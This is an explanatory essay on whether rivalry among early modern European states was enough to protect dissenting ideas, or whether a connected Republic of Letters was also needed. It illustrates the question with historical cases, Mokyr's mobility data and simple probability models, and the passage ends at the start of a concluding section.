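# Rival States and the Republic of Letters: Whether Dissent Needs Shared Channels as well as Competing Powers

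## Europe's rival states and the Republic of Letters

Between roughly 1500 and 1800, European scholars who exchanged letters, books and judgements across borders called their community the Republic of Letters and thought of themselves as fellow citizens of a state without territory. No single ruler controlled Europe, and many historians connect this political division with the survival of unorthodox ideas, since one prince might let a printer sell a book that another had burned. These historians disagree about whether division was enough on its own or helped only because scholars on both sides of a border read the same books and wrote to one another.

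### Who could stop a book

A region is politically fragmented when it is divided among several authorities, none of which can command the rest. Early modern Europe had centralized kingdoms such as France and Spain, a loose federation in the Dutch Republic, and self-governing cities in Italy and Switzerland. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of the German lands, had an emperor and an assembly (the Imperial Diet) but left much of its government to territorial princes and free cities. Religion divided Europe further after Martin Luther broke with Rome in 1517. Catholic, Lutheran and Calvinist authorities each claimed the right to decide what their subjects might believe, and they fought long wars over it.

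Dissent here means ideas that an author's own political or religious authority condemns or would suppress. Suppression is any act by which an authority keeps an idea out of print, out of the lecture hall or away from readers in its territory. Many people had the power to do this, and the church was the first to use it. In 1486 the archbishop of Mainz set up a censorship commission for his archbishopric, and a year later a papal bull required printers to seek approval before printing, as Wilke (2013) recounts in a survey of European censorship. From 1557 the Catholic Church also kept a running list of forbidden titles, the Index. Secular rulers followed the church. An imperial edict banned Luther's writings in 1521, and in 1529 the Diet ordered an official censor to read every text before it went to press.

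In 1530 the Diet made the princes and the other estates of the Empire responsible for censorship. In the towns, this work fell to city officials, council lawyers and, where there was a university, professors, who vetted manuscripts in their own subjects. A German theological pamphlet might therefore get into trouble with a pope, an emperor, a prince, a town lawyer or a professor, but these authorities did not act together. Emperors repeatedly had to remind princes to enforce the rules, and printers in some territories published texts that neighbouring authorities had banned. Wilke cautions that Protestant and Catholic territories did not censor in radically different ways. The case for fragmentation therefore should not depend on some states being tolerant. It can hold even if all of them are intolerant, provided that they ban different things, or the same things at different times.

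France concentrated its printing in Paris, which made printers easier to watch, but it had no single censor either. The royal chancellery, the police, the high courts (the parlements), the theology faculty, the assembly of clergy and the bishops all had a say, and the online encyclopaedia EHNE describes them as rivals whose verdicts could contradict one another. French control was still real. Between 1706 and 1788 the administration did not give explicit permission to more than a third of the works that authors and publishers submitted.

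Spain came closest to a unified system of censorship. The Inquisition answered directly to the crown, drew up its own list of forbidden books, controlled foreign books as they entered the country, visited workshops and libraries, and from 1614 made booksellers hand in an inventory every year. The Dutch Republic was at the other extreme. Its authorities did not require approval before printing and acted mostly when a foreign government complained, and the decentralised state made their decisions less effective. England moved from strict control towards the Dutch approach. The Tudors had put the printers' guild in charge of policing the trade, but in 1695 Parliament let the licensing law lapse, although the courts went on punishing "seditious libel" after publication.

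These differences gave authors the option of exit, meaning they could move themselves, their manuscripts or their printing to another jurisdiction. René Descartes had his *Discourse on the Method* printed in Leiden, in the Dutch Republic, in 1637, and even there he left his name off it. Huguenots, or French Calvinists, left France in large numbers after Louis XIV withdrew their legal protection in 1685, and their scholars formed new centres of learning in cities such as Berlin and Leiden.

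### A state without territory

The phrase "Republic of Letters" is older than the community that historians usually mean by it. Its earliest known use is in a 1417 letter from the Venetian humanist Francesco Barbaro, praising Poggio Bracciolini for the ancient manuscripts he had found. According to the historian Dirk van Miert, in *Intellectual and Academic Networks 1450–1800*, *respublica litteraria* probably meant little more then than the common business of learning. Erasmus of Rotterdam, the most famous scholar of his day, took up the term in the 1490s and made it familiar in the first decades of the next century. After Luther's revolt, when Europe had lost its religious unity, scholars could use the term to claim that they still shared a common world of learning. Historians generally date the end of the Republic to the last decades of the eighteenth century, when learned correspondence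 was becoming more national. Immanuel Kant exchanged many scholarly letters but never mentioned the Republic in his writings.

The Republic of Letters had no formal membership. Professors, secretaries, courtiers, physicians, lawyers and people rich enough to support themselves belonged to it by writing letters. Van Miert, in *What was the Republic of Letters*, even excludes scholars who failed to keep up a correspondence. Members included Catholics (the Jesuits among the most active), Protestants of every kind and a few Jews. A much-quoted description from 1699 also included all social classes and both sexes, but this was an ideal, and most women who took part did so behind the scenes.

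A letter that the French scholar Joseph Scaliger wrote in 1565, at twenty-five, illustrates what members of the Republic did for one another. He was living in a provincial castle during a civil war and writing to a man in Paris whom he had never met. He professed friendship, reported that he had corrected part of a dictionary the man had sent, and asked for the rest. He also emended a Greek passage in the Roman satirist Juvenal, asked the man to buy him another dictionary through a printer they both knew, promised to pay, and invited a contribution to his own book on the Roman author Varro. Most of the Republic's correspondence was a similar mixture of courtesy, errands and technical scholarship.

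Scholars also used letters to introduce students and send objects. A student would travel with a letter of recommendation and expect a welcome when he arrived. Scholars enclosed rubbings of coins, copies of inscriptions, medical recipes and dried plants, and the Zurich physician Conrad Gessner complained in 1560 when a colleague's letter arrived with nothing enclosed. The code of conduct required members to reply in reasonable time and to give credit for information they received, but many broke it. According to Anthony Grafton's *A Sketch Map of a Lost Continent* (2008), the great Latinist Justus Lipsius stole other scholars' corrections to Tacitus and then tried, without success, to erase the evidence.

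Correspondence was the core institution of the Republic of Letters, and it grew with the postal services. According to *Reassembling the Republic of Letters in the Digital Age* (Hotson and Wallnig, 2020), these services let ordinary men and women send letters across Europe as never before between 1500 and 1800. Some members made a career of relaying other people's news. Nicolas-Claude Fabri de Peiresc, a French collector, ranked as a leading citizen though he published nothing. Printers met and traded at the twice-yearly book fairs of Frankfurt and Leipzig. From 1597 a permanent imperial commission inspected the books on sale at Frankfurt, the main market for learned books. In the seventeenth century scholars founded formal academies, including the Accademia del Cimento in Florence in 1657, the Royal Society in London in 1660 and the Académie des sciences in Paris in 1666.

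The first learned journals appeared in Paris and London in 1665. Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, built the London journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*, from his own correspondence. He rewarded scholars who wrote to him about their experiments by printing their letters, and they sent more. Other editors filled their journals with reviews and summaries of new books. A reader far from the printing centres could now follow a debate without knowing anyone in it, which had been very difficult when scholarly news travelled only by private letter and book.

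The size of the Republic of Letters is uncertain. Citing the historian Paul Dibon, Melillo, Pascali and colleagues (2026), in *The Republic of Letters and the Rise of the West*, give about 1,200 active scholars in 1680 and perhaps ten times that number a century later. Van Miert, drawing on the historian Laurence Brockliss, reports a larger estimate of about 5,000 active correspondents in France alone by the French Revolution, and perhaps 30,000 in Europe as a whole. Van Miert's own rough estimate for about 1550 is already in the thousands. He assumes that Erasmus had 600 correspondents, that a middling Dutch scholar named Hadrianus Junius had 100, and that each of Junius's contacts had perhaps a dozen of their own.

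These counts cannot all measure the same thing, since nobody supposes that the Republic shrank between 1550 and 1680. Presumably the low figure covers only established scholars, while the high ones include provincial schoolmasters who had received a letter from Junius. The gap matters less than it might seem for the present question, because even 30,000 people would have been a very small fraction of Europe's population of well over a hundred million.

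### Division, connection and what each might explain

According to the argument from fragmentation, Europe's divisions made authors hard to silence because a ruler's power to suppress a book stopped at the border. To silence an author everywhere, all the authorities within reach of a press would have had to ban the same work and enforce the ban at the same time. But Europe's rulers were divided by faith, at war for much of the period, and often glad of the business that a neighbour's censorship sent to their own printers. If one place allowed the work to be printed, the author or the manuscript could go there, and the ban would fail even if no one had defended free speech. Van Miert makes a version of this argument when he writes that Europe's "political patchwork", together with the relative freedom of some of its parts, made the measures of the harsher authorities ineffective across the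 continent as a whole. He grants that suppression had local effects and that some authors died for what they wrote.

The added condition is integration, meaning the links that let ideas and reputations cross political borders: a shared language, post, trade, travel and common standards of judgement. Without them, a treatise printed safely in Leiden does nothing for a reader in Naples who cannot read its language, has never heard of it and has no way to get a copy. Latin, and later French, served most learned readers, and letters, fairs and journals did much to spread news of books and copies of them. On this view, dissent and new knowledge needed both many authorities and one connected audience. The economic historian Joel Mokyr is its best-known advocate. *An interview with Joel Mokyr, author of A Culture of Growth* summarises his position that Europe had the "best of all possible worlds",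 with the advantages of both fragmentation and a unified intellectual community.

People who argue about this often confuse three outcomes: a dissenting idea survives somewhere, it reaches readers elsewhere, and it contributes to economic growth. Evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

In 1553 the authorities of Calvinist Geneva executed Michael Servetus for heresy. The scholar Sebastian Castellio, who had once admired John Calvin, was horrified at Calvin's part in it. Working in Basel with local notables and foreign exiles, he compiled a book arguing that the state had no right to persecute people for their beliefs. Castellio used pseudonyms, and the Basel printer Joannes Oporinus published the book with a false imprint. The argument survived in print, where Geneva could not destroy it, but Grafton notes that it won few adherents at first. Later it reached writers such as Montaigne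 and, apparently, a few rulers.

The philosopher Giambattista Vico lived in Naples, in the Catholic south of Italy and far from the centres of the new philosophy. He learned about the theories of Baruch Spinoza and John Locke chiefly from Dutch journals written in Latin. The Dutch Republic's independence helps to explain why a press there could print such material, but for the ideas to reach Naples, a reader there also needed access to the journals and a knowledge of Latin.

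The evidence on growth is statistical. Melillo and colleagues divided Europe into 1,453 grid cells and examined what followed when a first letter from the Republic arrived in one of them. Because letters may have gone to places that were already on the rise, they relied on changes in postal routes that brought local aristocrats closer to relatives already in the network. They estimate that contact nearly doubled the number of applied scientists (such as engineers, mapmakers and agronomists) and of inventors about three decades later. This result concerns skilled people, and linking it to incomes requires further argument. It also tells us little about dissent. The association with applied scientists appears in correspondence about science and technology. The researchers detected no such association for letters on religion or philosophy, the subjects most likely to put an author on the Index,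 though they treat the comparison as only suggestive. Still, a network could have made Europe richer without doing much for its heretics, or the other way round.

Historians take three broad positions. The first is that rivalry was enough, because rulers who could not act together could not suppress an idea for good, and scholarly fellowship was welcome but not necessary. The second, Mokyr's, is that rivalry needed shared learning, because without a common audience a divided continent would have produced many small, separate orthodoxies. The third is that the Republic of Letters was too weak to play that role, because it was small, depended on the patronage of the authorities it would have had to resist, and was perhaps not even a single community. Koen Scholten, in *Rethinking the Republic of Letters*, prefers to speak of many Republics, a web of imagined communities whose members did not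 all know one another.

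## The view that rivalry between states was enough

People who think rivalry was enough start from the self-interest of rulers. They argue that a prince with competitors nearby had reason to tolerate dissent even if he did not value free thought, because intolerance would harm his own interests and often fail.

### Why a ruler might hold back

An early version of this view is the eighth thesis of Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). Kant observed that no European state could now neglect its own cultural development without losing power and influence among the others, so ambition alone would keep learning alive. He thought rivalry protected freedom too, because a ruler who stops citizens from seeking their own welfare in their own way damages commerce and so weakens the state abroad. Rulers therefore lift restrictions step by step and eventually permit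 general religious freedom. They had no money for public education because they had committed everything to future wars, and Kant hoped only that they would see the advantage of not obstructing their subjects' own slow efforts. He added the large condition that rulers have to know their own interest.

Eric Jones, in *The European Miracle* (1981), called this arrangement the "states system" and gave it a chapter, alongside others on natural disasters, overseas discoveries and the market economy. Mokyr's *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005) summarises the model, in which Europe's separate states behaved roughly like firms in a competitive market. They competed for tax revenue and for the best citizens, and could not risk driving either away. Governments therefore usually treated their most successful subjects with respect, taxed them with some restraint and tried to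 attract skilled craftsmen from elsewhere.

In *The Historical Evolution of Polities*, the economist Douglass North restated a theory he had first published in 1981, in which a ruler provides protection and enforces property rights in return for taxes. The terms he can get depend partly on how easily a rival, at home or abroad, could replace him and offer the same or better services. North's *The Paradox of the West* explained why many rulers still chose badly. A ruler grows richer if his subjects may keep part of what they earn, but richer and freer subjects are also better able to overthrow him, and a ruler who needs money for a war will not wait for growth. The Spanish crown turned to confiscation, local monopolies and ever higher taxes, and went bankrupt six times between 1557 and 1647. But Spain's choices did not bind the Dutch. Nobody knew in advance which policies would work, so a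 continent whose rulers tried many was more likely to contain a success than an empire with a single policy. North contrasted Europe with China, where decisions about property rights came from the centre and an emperor could reverse them.

North was explaining economic growth and political freedom, and his argument covers heretics only by extension. A ruler who loses taxpayers by confiscating their property may also lose scholars by persecuting them. Mokyr doubts the fiscal half of the argument. Britain was among the most successful economies but also among the most heavily taxed, and much of the revenue paid for wars that fragmentation had caused. Nor did governments consistently keep their most creative people. He thinks what mattered was that no power was strong enough to impose its orthodoxy on the whole continent.

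### How an idea outlasts its censors

Europe's rulers could rarely suppress the same idea at the same time, which Mokyr calls a coordination failure. Only the Catholic Church might have organised a joint effort, but it had lost the Protestant countries and much of its hold on France. Its leaders also fought among themselves. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV alienated the Habsburgs, the main Catholic power, and denounced Cardinal Reginald Pole, who was leading the Catholic restoration in England, as a heretic.

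Some arithmetic shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that each of N states suppresses a given idea with probability s, independently of the others. The probability that all of them suppress it is $s^N$, so the idea survives somewhere with probability $1 - s^N$. If s is 0.9, the idea's chance of survival is 10 per cent with one state, 65 per cent with ten and over 99 per cent with fifty, even though each state is very intolerant. If one state never suppresses anything, the idea survives whatever the others do.

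The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that with probability c all the states follow a common lead, and either all suppress the idea (with probability s) or all leave it alone. Otherwise they decide separately, as before. The correlation between any two states' decisions is then also c, and the idea survives with probability $1 - [cs + (1 - c)s^N]$. Adding states shrinks $(1 - c)s^N$ but leaves $cs$ unchanged, so the chance of survival cannot exceed $1 - cs$. With s at 0.9, the chances are as follows.

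| Number of states | Independent (c = 0) | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | All act as one (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 72% | 49% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 82% | 55% | 10% |

Fifty states whose actions have a correlation of 0.5 protect an idea less well than ten that act independently. If all fifty always act together, they protect it no better than one state would.

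New ideas can also be more likely to survive when states are rivals than when they act independently. If two states each ban half of all new ideas, and decide independently, both will ban the same quarter of them, and those ideas will be lost. No ideas are lost if each state makes a point of permitting whatever the other bans.

No one has measured this correlation for early modern Europe, and individual cases point in both directions. The Italian preacher Bernardino Ochino fled to Geneva when the Roman Inquisition summoned him, and later to England, which he had to leave when the Catholic Mary Tudor took the throne. Zurich expelled him, and Poland, then a relatively tolerant country, banished him in 1564 at the papacy's urging. He died in Moravia. Catholics and Protestants disliked his views for their own reasons, and the pope could still put pressure on a distant king, so his enemies did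 not need a joint plan. Copernican astronomy also had opponents on both sides. The Lutheran reformer Philipp Melanchthon thought that wise rulers should restrain people who claimed the earth moved. According to *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (Mokyr, 2017), the Jesuits would have loved to suppress the theory but could not impose their will north of the Alps.

Tommaso Campanella, an Italian monk and philosopher, benefited from the rivalry between France and Spain. He spent twenty-seven years in a Neapolitan jail, officially for plotting against Spain, and was in trouble again soon after his release. The French ambassador helped him reach France, where the authorities did not have to agree with him to protect him, because they were glad of a chance to embarrass the Spanish. He died in Paris, in favour at court.

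The number of independent authorities is also uncertain. Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome, counted twelve kingdoms, three "respectable commonwealths" and a variety of smaller states. Mokyr would add the provincial estates, universities, boroughs and guilds that had their own powers within those states, though authorities under one crown were presumably more likely to ban the same things. The number could also fall. *Why Europe?*, which builds on the historian Walter Scheidel's work, compares Europe with China's Warring States period, when rival states competed for centuries until one conquered the others. The arithmetic does not explain why no state conquered the rest of Europe.

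### Leaving, and being wanted

A threatened author could go to a safe place himself instead of waiting for his ideas to reach one. Gibbon thought that anyone who displeased a modern tyrant could easily find "a secure refuge, a new fortune adequate to his merit" in another country. The case of the philosopher Christian Wolff nearly fits this description. In 1723 Wolff's colleagues at Halle persuaded the king of Prussia that his ideas endangered the realm, and the king ordered him to leave within forty-eight hours or be hanged. Wolff left and took a post at Marburg, and in 1740 the next king, Frederick the Great, invited him to return.

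The possibility of leaving also affected people who never left. If a ruler expects a scholar to escape and go on writing next door, he gains little by persecuting him and loses a scholar. Mokyr believes that by about 1700 most governments had realised this and largely stopped trying to persecute scholars. The French philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius published *De l'Esprit* in 1758, and the Paris theologians condemned it. He spent time in England and Potsdam, but by 1765 he was home and back in favour.

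Moving abroad did not protect everyone. While the sceptic Pierre Bayle was in Rotterdam, the French authorities jailed his brother Jacob, reputedly because they could not reach Pierre, and Jacob died in jail. Mokyr treats the executions of Servetus in 1553 and Giordano Bruno in 1600 as exceptions and remarks that the victims had been careless. That is hard to test, because almost any failed escape looks careless afterwards. His list of ten "successful rebels" includes both Campanella and the logician Petrus Ramus, who died in the St Bartholomew's massacre of 1572. Evidently Mokyr is counting the success of the rebels' ideas, whether or not they survived themselves.

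Rulers also competed to attract scholars. In 1666 the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani, a former student of Galileo, received lucrative offers from Louis XIV of France and John II Casimir of Poland. According to Mokyr, Grand Duke Ferdinand de' Medici then made a counteroffer and appointed him court mathematician, so Viviani gained from the competition without leaving Florence. Louis did bring the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens and the Italian astronomer Giovanni Domenico Cassini to Paris. Rulers sought scholars partly for prestige, but scholars were also useful. Many had trained as physicians, some tutored princes' children or gave political advice, and Galileo had designed a compass for aiming guns.

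The Viviani story is good evidence that rulers bid against one another, but weaker evidence about dissent. Kings wanted Viviani because he was famous, and nothing in the story suggests that they would have paid as much for an obscure heretic. Such competition gives an eminent scholar bargaining power, which he may use to protect any unpopular opinions he holds.

### Counting the travellers

In his 2005 paper, a draft he marked as incomplete and preliminary, Mokyr also tried to measure how much scholars moved. He collected data on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750, using the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and the Galileo Project, an online database. For each person he recorded the number of moves (including moves within a country), whether the person died outside their country of birth, and the distance between the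 towns of birth and death.

Mokyr counted deaths abroad in two ways, because borders in Germany and Italy made "outside the country" ambiguous. His broad count treated a Saxon who died in Berlin as having died abroad, while his narrow count treated Germany, Italy and Britain as single countries. The share who died abroad was 36 per cent by the broad count and 17 per cent by the narrow one. The table gives his broad-count averages by date of birth.

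| Born | Average moves | Died abroad | Average distance, birth to death (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | 4.2 | 45% | 341 |
| 1500–1550 | 4.8 | 50% | 265 |
| 1550–1600 | 3.9 | 46% | 284 |
| 1600–1650 | 3.4 | 24% | 257 |
| 1650–1700 | 3.3 | 32% | 305 |
| 1700–1750 | 3.6 | 34% | 384 |

Mokyr concludes that mobility peaked when intolerance was at its worst and then declined because scholars had less need to flee. The first two measures broadly fit this account, although both rise again at the end. He writes that all three show similar trends, but the distances do not, since the people born last ended up farthest from home. Even a clear decline could have several explanations, because scholars moved to study and to earn a living as well as to escape. Mokyr admits that he could not separate these motives without examining each life.

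Mokyr concludes that mobility was extremely high in Germany and Italy, where fragmentation was greatest, but the comparison between countries also only partly supports this. Among Europeans, the Swiss moved most, at 5.6 times on average, followed by scholars from the Habsburg lands and eastern Europe at 5.2 and Germans at 5.1. The French moved least, at 2.8. Italians moved only 3.3 times, below the overall average of 3.7 and slightly less than the British. Italians look mobile on the broad count of deaths abroad, partly because a short journey could cross a border in Italy but not in France. By the narrow count, they were unusually likely to die in their own country.

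A more serious problem is that the sample comes from reference works, which include people whom later scholars thought important. A thinker whom the authorities silenced at twenty-five probably left nothing to include, so the sample cannot show how often suppression worked, a number required for the survival formula. It also has only 24 people from the Middle East and Asia, too few to compare Europe with places where Mokyr believes exit was not an option. It does show that a large minority of Europe's eminent scholars died under a different ruler from the one they were born under, so exit was at least a realistic possibility for such people.

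### What an exile needs on arrival

Someone who crosses a border with a manuscript still needs an income, people who can read the work, and some reason for them to take it seriously. Bayle lost his teaching post in Rotterdam in 1693 but could stay on in peace because his books had made him famous across Europe. Mokyr says reputations made through publication and correspondence with other scholars were decisive in all his examples of courtly patronage. If so, Viviani's offers from Paris and Poland depended on links between scholars as well as on rivalry between kings. The same links let authors print abroad what they could not print at home, and gave them a larger audience.

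The view's defenders assumed some of these links, though they gave rivalry most of the credit. Kant described a continent whose states were "closely knit together through commerce", and he hoped that they would eventually submit to a common law. North wrote that Europe was "politically fragmented; but it was integrated", by a shared Christian belief system and by connections that carried new techniques quickly from one part to another.

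The best reply is that a refuge requires very little connection. An exile needs only one patron, who may protect him for reasons unrelated to his ideas, as France did with Campanella. A physician can earn his living among people who never read his books, and Spinoza supported himself largely by grinding lenses. If patrons decide independently, the survival arithmetic applies to them too, and they are unlikely to all refuse. This reply seems right about survival, but it is much less convincing about whether the idea will reach anyone beyond the patron's court.

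The Chinese scholar Chu Shun-shui found such a patron. He stayed loyal to the Ming dynasty after its overthrow in 1644 and fled to Annam, in what is now Vietnam, where the authorities imprisoned him. He then went to Japan, which twice refused him permission to stay before finally granting it. He became adviser to the lord Mitsukuni, attracted a considerable following and influenced Japanese Confucianism, a tradition he and his hosts already shared. His work remained unknown in China until another generation of refugees found it in Japan after 1898, more than two hundred years after his death.

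## The view that rivalry worked only within a shared world of learning

Chu Shun-shui's exile in Japan preserved his work but won it no readers in China. Since the eighteenth century, several writers have thought that heretics and exiles in Europe did better because Europe's rival states had something in common. They differed on what that was, and only the later writers claimed that rivalry would have achieved little without it.

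### From commerce to a common culture

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in "Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences" that nothing was better for learning than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". The essay was published early in 1742, according to the editor's foreword to *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary* (Hume, 1987). Hume also thought that learning could not arise without free government, and that to look for its beginnings in a monarchy was "to expect a contradiction" (both passages are quoted in a blog post, *The following passages*, 2014). So he ranked connected states as the best setting for learning, but he did not say that rival states without trade would make no progress in it.

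Hume's second argument for small states, unrelated to censorship, was that they stop "the progress of authority as well as that of power", a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022). By authority he meant the influence of a great reputation, which he thought could fascinate people as much as a king could and do as much damage to free inquiry. Neighbours who trade and exchange works of art are also jealous of one another, so they do not simply accept each other's judgments. A fashionable opinion therefore spreads until it reaches a country whose prejudices it offends, where people examine it more carefully.

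A dispute about the shape of the earth fits this account. Newton's followers held that the earth was flattened at the poles, and Descartes's followers that it was elongated. In 1736 two French mathematicians, Pierre Louis Maupertuis and Alexis-Claude Clairaut, went to Lapland to measure it, and their results supported Newton, as Mokyr (2007) recounts in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*. The fame of Newton and Descartes had not settled the question. The measurements could persuade people only because both camps accepted the same kind of evidence, so the outcome depended on common standards as well as rivalry.

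Edward Gibbon, a friend of Hume's, wrote in his history of Rome that Europe's division was good for liberty, and that its states were connected by "the general resemblance of religion, language, and manners". He contrasted them with Rome, whose empire had "filled the world" and left a fugitive nowhere to go. Gibbon emphasized the likeness between states, whereas Hume emphasized their dealings with one another, and either can exist without the other. Merchants can trade for centuries without reading each other's philosophers, and two peoples with the same faith may have no regular contact. Gibbon's "resemblance of religion" is also an odd phrase for Europe after the Reformation, but presumably he meant what Catholics and Protestants still had in common as Christians.

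According to Mokyr, the French sociologist Jean Baechler argued that political division has to exist within a region that is more or less unified in culture, so that people can experiment independently and still learn from one another. Small, isolated islands would waste most discoveries, because few people could use each one, and a single empire would have too little competition. The best arrangement lies in between, with a market for ideas "much larger than the unit of control". By the market for ideas, Mokyr means the setting in which authors compete to persuade readers. The unit of control is the territory in which one authority can punish them.

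### Why a closed market could not repay an author

Mokyr contributed an economic explanation of why authors needed this larger market. A mathematician who spends five years on a proof does nearly all the work before anyone reads it, and each further reader adds almost none. Economists call this a fixed cost. If only the educated people of one small duchy can read the proof, they are probably too few to justify five years' work, however safe the author is among them. Mokyr concludes that fragmentation is "never a sufficient condition" for new ideas to flourish. In a column for VoxEU based on his book *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he compares authors with the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, who told James Watt in 1769 that Watt's steam engine was not worth making for three counties, but was well worth making "for all the world".

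Hume was more cautious about what demand could achieve. Marginal Revolution also quotes his remark that a country with buyers of books will never lack booksellers, but may well have readers and no authors. A larger audience raises the reward for good work without guaranteeing that anyone can produce it. Mokyr's partial answer is that a wide market also draws on a larger and more varied pool of talent.

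While a wide audience raised the reward, political division reduced the risk, and Mokyr puts the two effects together in a diagram. As a region becomes more fragmented, persecution becomes less effective and more ideas escape it, so one curve rises. If audiences stop at state borders, they shrink at the same time, so the other curve falls. Let $S(f)$ be the number of ideas that escape suppression at a level of fragmentation $f$, and $A(f)$ the number that audiences can reward. The number of ideas that actually appear is the smaller of the two:

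$$\min[S(f),\ A(f)]$$

The diagram runs from an imaginary "China", where authors have a large audience but persecution is effective, to what Mokyr calls a purely metaphorical "Africa", where authors are safe but have few readers. Both produce few ideas. Europe produced more because its scholars' audience no longer depended on the size of the state they lived in, which raised the diagram's falling curve.

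The word "only" in this view comes from taking the smaller number. It means that a larger audience cannot compensate for persecution, nor safety for a lack of readers. But in Mokyr's 2005 paper the argument is about costs and benefits, which works differently. Suppose that an author writes when

$$rM - pL > F$$

where $M$ is the size of the audience, $r$ the reward per reader, $p$ the chance of punishment, $L$ the harm it would do him and $F$ the cost of the work. Integration raises $M$ and fragmentation lowers $p$. Both help, but a large enough audience can now make a dangerous book worth writing, and a safe enough author can be content with few readers. The cost-benefit version seems more realistic for individual authors, and it supports "rivalry worked better because" rather than "rivalry worked only because".

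### Payment in reputation

The comparison with Boulton is incomplete because his customers paid for their engines, whereas readers seldom paid scholars for their ideas, which anyone could repeat once they were in print. According to Mokyr, scholars were rewarded mainly with reputation, and other scholars decided who deserved it because they were best able to judge the work. Patrons supplied the income and relied on this judgment. A prince who could not follow a proof could still learn what mathematicians thought of its author and hire him on that basis.

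Credit went to whoever published first. Mokyr treats this priority as a kind of property right, although it did not let discoverers stop others from using their discoveries. Scholars gained no reputation from a discovery they kept secret, so they had good reason to share their findings across the continent. They also had good reason to quarrel over priority. Newton fought Leibniz over who had invented calculus, and the Dutch anatomists Jan Swammerdam and Reinier de Graaf fought over a technique for studying female reproductive organs. Robert Boyle was one of the richest men in England and did not need a salary from a patron, yet it annoyed him when people used his work without attribution, so he must have valued the credit for itself.

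A foreign institution could give that credit. Anthonie van Leeuwenhoek, a prosperous Dutch draper who studied nature through microscopes, held no university chair. He reported his findings in Dutch to the Royal Society in London, which published many of his letters and elected him a Fellow in 1680, an honour he had engraved on his tombstone. He did not need to go into exile to find an audience in London that his own town could not give him.

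Exiles could also take their reputations with them, unlike their land. Jan Comenius, a Protestant educator, fled Moravia early in the Thirty Years War and settled in Poland. He later moved to England when an admirer invited him, left because of the civil war there, and passed through Sweden and Hungary before settling in Amsterdam, where he died. He lost his family and his books along the way. But he had written the leading Latin textbook of his generation, and his standing was worth nearly as much in Amsterdam as in Poland. Mokyr notes that his offers included the presidency of the newly founded Harvard College.

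Readers could also put pressure on a publisher directly. When Pierre Bayle, in Rotterdam, had to explain passages that critics considered obscene or too kind to atheists, he cut the worst of them from his book. So many prospective buyers protested that the publisher printed the complete original text as an appendix. The buyers succeeded partly because the Dutch authorities were lenient. A Spanish publisher probably wouldn't have taken the same risk.

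A continental reputation is also the kind of authority that worried Hume. Mokyr compares the scholarly community to a "winner-take-all tournament" with a few international superstars, and writes that the Royal Society and the Paris academy were soon in a position to pick the winners. The Royal Society, for instance, preferred the Italian Marcello Malpighi's work to Swammerdam's. A connected audience can also make the same mistake together. About fifty years after William Harvey published his discovery that the blood circulates, the English physician Thomas Browne recalled that the schools of Europe had at first condemned it "by a general vote". VoxEU cites the case as an example of how ideas were tested across the continent. Harvey did win in the end, but for a time he faced the uniform opinion that Hume expected borders to prevent.

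### Five states and one book

An example with invented numbers separates the effects of division and connection. Suppose that a region has 5,000 readers and that each authority in it has a 0.3 probability of tolerating a given book. The region may be a single empire, five sealed states with 1,000 readers each, or five connected states of the same size. The states decide independently, and each receives the manuscript. If the states are connected and at least one tolerates the book, half the readers in the intolerant states can get it.

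The empire has a 30 per cent chance of allowing the book, so the expected number of readers is 0.3 × 5,000, or 1,500. With five states, the chance that at least one allows it is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83 per cent. But if the states are sealed, each contributes an expected 0.3 × 1,000 readers, so the total is still 1,500. Division makes the book much more likely to survive but does not increase its expected readership.

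Connection lets the book reach some readers in intolerant states. On average 3,500 readers live in such states, but 840 of these come from the cases in which all five states ban the book and nobody gets it. Half of the remaining 2,660 get the book, which adds 1,330 readers and brings the total to about 2,830.

Fixed costs make a larger difference. Suppose a printer needs 2,000 readers to start work and knows beforehand which states will tolerate the book. No sealed state has that many readers, so nobody prints it. In the connected region, one tolerant state is enough, since it provides 1,000 readers and the other four provide 500 each.

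| Arrangement | Book survives | Expected readers | Printed if it needs 2,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One empire | 30% | 1,500 | 30% |
| Five sealed states | 83% | 1,500 | 0% |
| Five connected states | 83% | 2,830 | 83% |

The final column is the case for fragmentation plus integration in its simplest form. It depends on several assumptions, and changing them is instructive.

The 83 per cent figure assumes that readers in intolerant states can get banned books. If tolerant states trade only with each other, the printer needs two of them, and the chance of printing falls to 47 per cent. It would not take much smuggling to restore the higher figure. A printer in the only tolerant state needs another 1,000 readers, which is a quarter of the 4,000 in the other states. Mokyr calls what a reader must spend to obtain a piece of knowledge its access cost. Printing, cheaper paper and better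 postal services all lowered this cost, and presumably raised the share of readers a foreign printer could reach.

The size of the fixed cost also matters. If the book needs 4,000 readers, three of the five connected states must tolerate it, which happens only 16 per cent of the time. The empire still prints it 30 per cent of the time. Very expensive projects may therefore suit an empire better, especially if the ruler pays. Mokyr gives the example of the Chinese encyclopaedia *Gujin tushu jicheng*, published with imperial sponsorship in 1726. It had 10,000 chapters and some 850,000 pages. Its editor, Chen Menglei, also depended on his sponsor's favour. The authorities arrested and deported him twice, and the emperor had his name removed from the work.

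The most doubtful assumption is that connected states still decide independently, since the channels that carry books can also spread condemnations. Mokyr argues on VoxEU that Europe's intellectual unity was rooted in Latin and in the structure of the Christian Church. The Church was also the body most likely to organise joint suppression. Mokyr cites the execution of the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus as a case in which the conservative powers did act together. If the five connected states follow a common lead half the time, the book's chance of survival falls to 57 per cent and its expected readership to about 2,165. That is still more readers than the sealed states provide, but the book loses much of its protection. On these numbers, Europe benefited from a kind of connection in which scholars were in closer touch with each other than their censors were.

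### What rivalry could do alone

Whether rivalry worked "only because" scholars shared a world of learning depends on what it was supposed to achieve.

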